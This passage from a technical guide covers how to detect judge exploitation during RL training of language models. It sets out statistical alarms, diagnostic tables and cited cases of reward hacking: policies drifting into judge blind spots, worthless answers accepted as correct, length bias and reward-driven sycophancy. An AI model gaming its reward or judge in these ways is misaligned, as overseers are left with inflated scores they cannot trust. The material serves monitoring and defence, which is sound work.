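| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 94% |
| Pass rate minus the old correction | 43% |
| Old error rates (Rogan–Gladen) | 92% |
| Pass rate minus a fresh correction | 20% |

The old correction makes accuracy appear to double, when it had fallen slightly. The third row uses a different method, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which stores the judge's error rates instead of the average difference:

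accuracy = (pass rate − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR)

This formula handles a change in accuracy correctly as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Self-play changed them, and the small denominator, 0.313 here, magnified the resulting error. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

Fiedler found the same problem when comparing two ordinary models, neither trained against the judge. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. One comparison on these questions used the same calibration for both models and ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Two checkpoints from one run may resemble each other more than Qwen and Gemma do, but the training pushes them toward answers that the judge misjudges.

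Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing whether the old calibration still holds for each policy, using a small labeled sample from that policy. Their experiment used GPT-5 in place of people. The calibration held for three policies but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high. When the test fails, they advise recalibrating or making no claim about that policy's absolute quality.

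A failed test is good evidence that the correction has drifted, but a drift of several points can easily go undetected. With 200 human verdicts at each of two checkpoints and the disagreement rate from the worked example, the correction would have to change by about 9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A monitor who has already collected the new verdicts should use them to estimate a fresh correction, whatever the test result.

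The correction is also no longer valid if anyone edits the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that adding more "yes" than "no" examples to a judge's instructions raised a model's measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, although the answers had not changed.

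## Running the checks during training and reading them together

The training judge can compare thousands of answers at every checkpoint, but careful readers are too slow and expensive to use that often. A monitor therefore needs a schedule that combines fast and slow checks, a rule for when to raise an alarm, and a plan for what to do after one.

### Before the first step

Before training starts, the monitor should freeze the stored answers, judge versions, answer key and sampling settings from the earlier tests. The monitor should also set aside separate prompts for regular checks, for confirming alarms and for the final evaluation, and define an alarm rule, including who has the authority to stop the run. The monitor should then take every reading once on the untrained policy as a baseline.

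An early audit can also show which faults to watch for. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that judge models sometimes accept as correct mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this kind in only six. The test was somewhat artificial, because the small policy model almost never produced such answers until the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. The method also covers only known faults.

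Predicting when exploitation will start is harder. Lyu and colleagues predicted the timing fairly well in their own setup, but *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the initial rate of cheating did not determine when cheating took over during training on programming tasks. The timing varied between training recipes and between repeated runs, so regular checks are needed throughout the run.

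### What to measure and when

| When | Readings | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint | Training judge's win rate for the policy against the starting policy; average length; share of answers cut off, refused or heavily formatted; variety of answers; judge replies that the software cannot parse | Early warning |
| Every few checkpoints | Held-out judge's win rates against frozen opponents; accuracy on known answers; a batch of verdicts from careful readers or a gold judge | Alarm |
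| Less often, and after any alarm | Comparisons with archived checkpoints; answers read in full; a fresh estimate of the training judge's errors | Diagnosis |
| Once, at the end | Sealed prompts and an unused judge or group of raters | Final result |

The readings in the first row take little effort and can catch faults that a test of the judge before training misses. The company MiniMax first used more varied training data and adversarial examples to try to remove its reward model's bias toward long answers. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), this often failed to prevent the bias from affecting training. The team then tracked whether the policy's answers were getting longer without better results, and recalibrated the reward model as soon as this happened.

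Counting unparseable replies guards against software that silently replaces them with a default score. In a prototype that Wahi describes, an optimizer replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken judge as the best.

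Variety matters because a policy that gives nearly the same answer every time has little left to learn from comparisons. In Sarr's toy experiment, the policy had almost stopped varying its output by the third round.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions. The training judge, GPT-4o mini, scored each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, graded the same new answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

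Yang and colleagues looked at the direction of the two curves and ignored the size of the gap between them. A constant bias in either judge can create a gap, but it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. They also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited, because a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could make the curves move in opposite directions.

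The monitor can use these readings to stop a run but, as with any held-out judge, should not use them to set rewards, build training data, or choose settings or a checkpoint. Wahi's system takes only the overall pass rate from its held-out cases and hides the individual failures from the models that rewrite prompts. But most of his held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so they could reveal little except a gross failure.

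### When the alarm comes

In the G/B example, training moves a policy from good responses (G) into the judge's blind spot (B) over thirty steps. Suppose that every five steps, a true judge compares the policy's new answers with the starting policy's stored ones, and a coin flip settles each tie. When the win rate is near 50%, its standard error is √(0.25/n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 200 comparisons and 7.1 for 50.

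| Step | Share of B | Expected win rate | Standard errors below half, 200 comparisons | Standard errors below half, 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 46.2% | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 28.0% | 38.5% | 3.25 | 1.63 |
| 15 | 51.4% | 26.8% | 6.56 | 3.28 |
| 20 | 74.2% | 15.4% | 9.78 | 4.89 |

With 200 comparisons per check, the expected win rate at step 5 is about one standard error below half, which could easily be chance. At step 10, when 28% of the responses are in the blind spot, it is 3.25 standard errors below half. With 50 comparisons per check, the win rate does not fall that clearly below half until about step 15. The smaller batches need 150 verdicts to raise the alarm instead of 400, but by then more than half of the responses are bad.

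**Repeated looks.** A threshold that is safe for a single check can produce many false alarms over a long run. If the alarm sounds whenever the win rate is more than 1.64 standard errors below half, a policy that has not changed will trigger it 5% of the time at each look. Over six independent looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the six looks, leaving 0.83% for each. The threshold is then about 2.4 standard errors below half, which in whole numbers means the alarm sounds if the policy wins 82 or fewer of 200 comparisons. In the G/B run, that happens 8% of the time at step 5 and 79% at step 10. With batches of 50, the alarm sounds at 16 wins or fewer, which happens 21% of the time at step 10 and 84% at step 15.

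Another way to limit false alarms is to require two bad readings in a row. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 answers every 10 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited if its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least 5 points above the starting level at two consecutive checks. This filters out isolated flukes but delays the alarm by one check. In the G/B run, a bad reading at step 10 could not trigger an alarm until step 15, when the share of B has almost doubled.

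The level of the threshold can matter even more. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as self-praise or a particular format. They counted exploitation as starting at the first step where both the excess reward and the share of high-scoring answers with that feature passed set thresholds. In the six runs that showed exploitation, it started between step 68 and step 478. In one run, changing the thresholds moved the detected start from step 301 to step 443.

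The monitor can use a sequential test, which keeps a running score across batches instead of judging each one separately. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 1.1 whenever the policy loses a comparison and by 0.9 whenever it wins. The alarm sounds if the score reaches 20. As long as the policy wins at least half the time, the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to at most one in 20, however long the run lasts.

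With 200 comparisons at each look and the expected numbers of wins and losses, the score is about 1.7 after step 5 and about 61 after step 10, so this alarm also comes at step 10. The next table compares the two methods when the monitor checks the running score after each batch:

| | Fixed threshold | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm by step 10 of the G/B run | 80% | 73% |
| Chance of an alarm within six looks if the true win rate stays at 45% | 60% | More than 80% |
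| Longer run than planned | Needs a new threshold | Needs no change |
| Prompts | Can be the same at each look | Must be new at each look |

The fixed threshold is slightly better at catching a fast decline. The sequential test is better at catching a small, lasting one, because each batch adds to the evidence from earlier batches. For the same reason, each batch needs new prompts and new stored answers. If the stored answers were unusually good by chance, reusing them would count the same chance error with every batch. For most runs I would use the fixed threshold on a reusable set of prompts, and add the sequential test if there are enough prompts for both.

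*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) used a sequential test to compare versions of a model. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation performance with hundreds of prompts, and its tolerance can be adjusted to ignore changes too small to matter. Multiplying the running score above by 1.094 after each loss and 0.894 after each win would allow for a win rate as low as 47%.

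### What the combinations mean

A single reading seldom identifies the cause of a problem. The last column below gives the test to run first.

| Pattern | Likely causes | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge up, held-out judge flat | Exploitation, or a real gain that the held-out judge misses | Have careful readers judge the pairs on which the two judges disagree |
| Both judges up, known-answer accuracy down | A shared blind spot, or lost skill on checkable tasks alongside gains elsewhere | Measure both judges' error rates on current answers |
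| All readings flat | Little change in the policy, saturated opponents, gains and losses that cancel, or a blind spot in every check | Measure the distance from the starting policy, then read answers by prompt type |
| Wins over the last checkpoint, losses to an older one | A cycle, or exploitation if different judges gave the two results | Have one judge compare all the checkpoints |
| Fall on one type of prompt only | A blind spot that those prompts trigger, a narrow loss of skill, or chance | Repeat the check on new prompts of that type |
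| Training judge down too | A failed update or a general loss of skill | Check the fitting error and known-answer accuracy |
| Judges with scoring criteria prefer the new policy, judges without them prefer the old one | Criteria that leave out something important | Read the disputed answers and revise the criteria |

The experiment with injected biases includes a case close to the second row. After training with the self-praise bias, a model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. A team that relied on Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the winners, would have missed this drop, because the model's score there went from 10.3 to 10.5.

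The last row comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Strong judges that followed the training criteria preferred the trained model, while strong judges without the criteria preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present in an answer, such as completeness. A better judge would not have fixed this, because the criteria were incomplete.

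Splitting the results by prompt type also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 types and a 5% risk for each, at least one would show a significant fall about 64% of the time even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction should therefore cover prompt types as well as looks.

### Telling exploitation from its look-alikes

If accuracy falls, the policy may have lost a skill without exploiting the judge. Repeating the earlier audit of the training judge on pairs of right and wrong answers shows which has happened. If the judge's error rate has risen since before training, the policy is exploiting the judge, and if it is unchanged, the problem is lost skill. Both can happen in the same run.

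Other runs of the same recipe can serve as controls. In the three Gemma runs from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that showed exploitation, the judge accepted 75% to 82% of wrong answers, up from 54%. The share of answers cut off by the length limit also rose, from 14% to between 40% and 44%. The two clean runs showed no comparable rise in either measure. In the Qwen runs, however, the accepted wrong answers became shorter, so the direction of a change in length is not a reliable sign by itself.

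In a cycle, the training judge will prefer some older checkpoints to newer ones. In the G/B run it never prefers an older checkpoint, although the true judge always does. The monitor must use a single judge for the whole grid, because mixing results from the two judges could make plain exploitation look like a cycle.

A change in length or style may be harmless, so the monitor has to test whether the change itself raises the reward. It can trim the new policy's answers to their former length without removing content, then have the training judge and careful readers compare the policies again. If the training judge no longer prefers the new policy but the readers' verdicts haven't changed, the extra length was probably raising the reward. The monitor can also compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt with and without a suspicious feature.

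*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the second method to investigate a harmless verbal habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Users and employees noticed the habit, but no evaluation score fell sharply enough to reveal it. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

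The investigators then compared training outputs for the same tasks. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. Creature mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, even though the reward never applied to the samples without it. A fault that appears on one type of prompt can therefore spread to others, so the monitor should keep checking other types of prompt after finding the fault's source.

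A saturated opponent is easier to identify, because checkpoints that scored about the same against it will again get different scores when the monitor tests their stored answers against a stronger opponent.

Noise should disappear on a new set of prompts, but some of it comes from the judge, as with the confident verdicts between equivalent answers in *S-SPPO*. To measure the judge's noise, the monitor can reword some answers without changing their content and have the judge compare each with its original. If its verdicts often strongly favor one version, small changes in the win rate are less reliable.

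### After an alarm

A warning is useful only if someone is willing to stop because of it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It began a full rollback to the previous version three days after completing the release.

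The favorable user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's trials use the same kind of rating among their measures. The expert testers were a more independent check. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over qualitative concerns like theirs, even when the metrics look good.

The first job after pausing a run is to read the answers on which the judges disagree. At step 10 of the G/B run, the training judge and the true judge pick opposite winners in about 60 of 200 pairs, and the training judge prefers the newer answer in about 53 of those. Readers should describe the fault without knowing which judge picked which answer. They should also read some pairs on which the judges agree, in case both have missed something.

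Next, the monitor repeats the comparison on the prompts reserved for confirming alarms. A reasonable rule is to confirm the alarm if the policy wins at most 87 of 200 new comparisons. An unchanged policy would win that few about 4% of the time, and the step-10 policy about 94% of the time. The new result also gives a less biased estimate of the damage, because a reading that triggers an alarm is likely to be lower than the true win rate.

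The team should then return to the last sound checkpoint, which may be earlier than the last one without an alarm. At step 5 of the G/B run, 12.5% of the responses are already in the blind spot, up from 5% at the start. Detecting the resulting decline reliably would take about 1,400 comparisons, so restarting from the beginning is probably less work. In a long run, the team can test several saved checkpoints and choose one from well before the decline.

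Restoring old weights is not enough if the drifted policy has written training data. OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

Finally, the team has to repair the judge, or training will produce the same exploitation again. The team can collect trusted verdicts on the disputed pairs, retrain the judge on some of them and test it on the rest. A partial repair mostly just delays the exploitation. If the G/B judge prefers B 75% of the time instead of always, the policy takes ten steps instead of five to go from 12.5% to 28% bad responses.

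Fixing one fault may also lead the policy to another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy began exploiting a different one just 10 steps later in one run and 20 in another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a correction that almost eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, three of four reward models then favored short answers more strongly than they had favored either short or long answers before the correction. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the check should measure the correlation among those answers.

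Overcorrecting for length can be just as damaging as not correcting for it. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a policy shortened its responses by 35% when its reward had no length correction and lengthened them by 34% under the full correction. No version of the reward produced a large, lasting gain in accuracy.

Some teams refit the judge throughout training instead of waiting for a check to flag a problem. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a reward to tell human-written answers from the policy's. The policy exploited length when the reward was frozen, and refitting the reward on recent answers suppressed this. Frequent updates are riskier when the judge has no outside reference. In Sarr's toy experiment, updating the judge after every ten policy updates instead of after every one raised the final average quality from 1.59 to 1.91.

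Before resuming, the monitor should rescore the stored answers from every checkpoint with the repaired judge and collect new trusted verdicts to replace those used in the repair.
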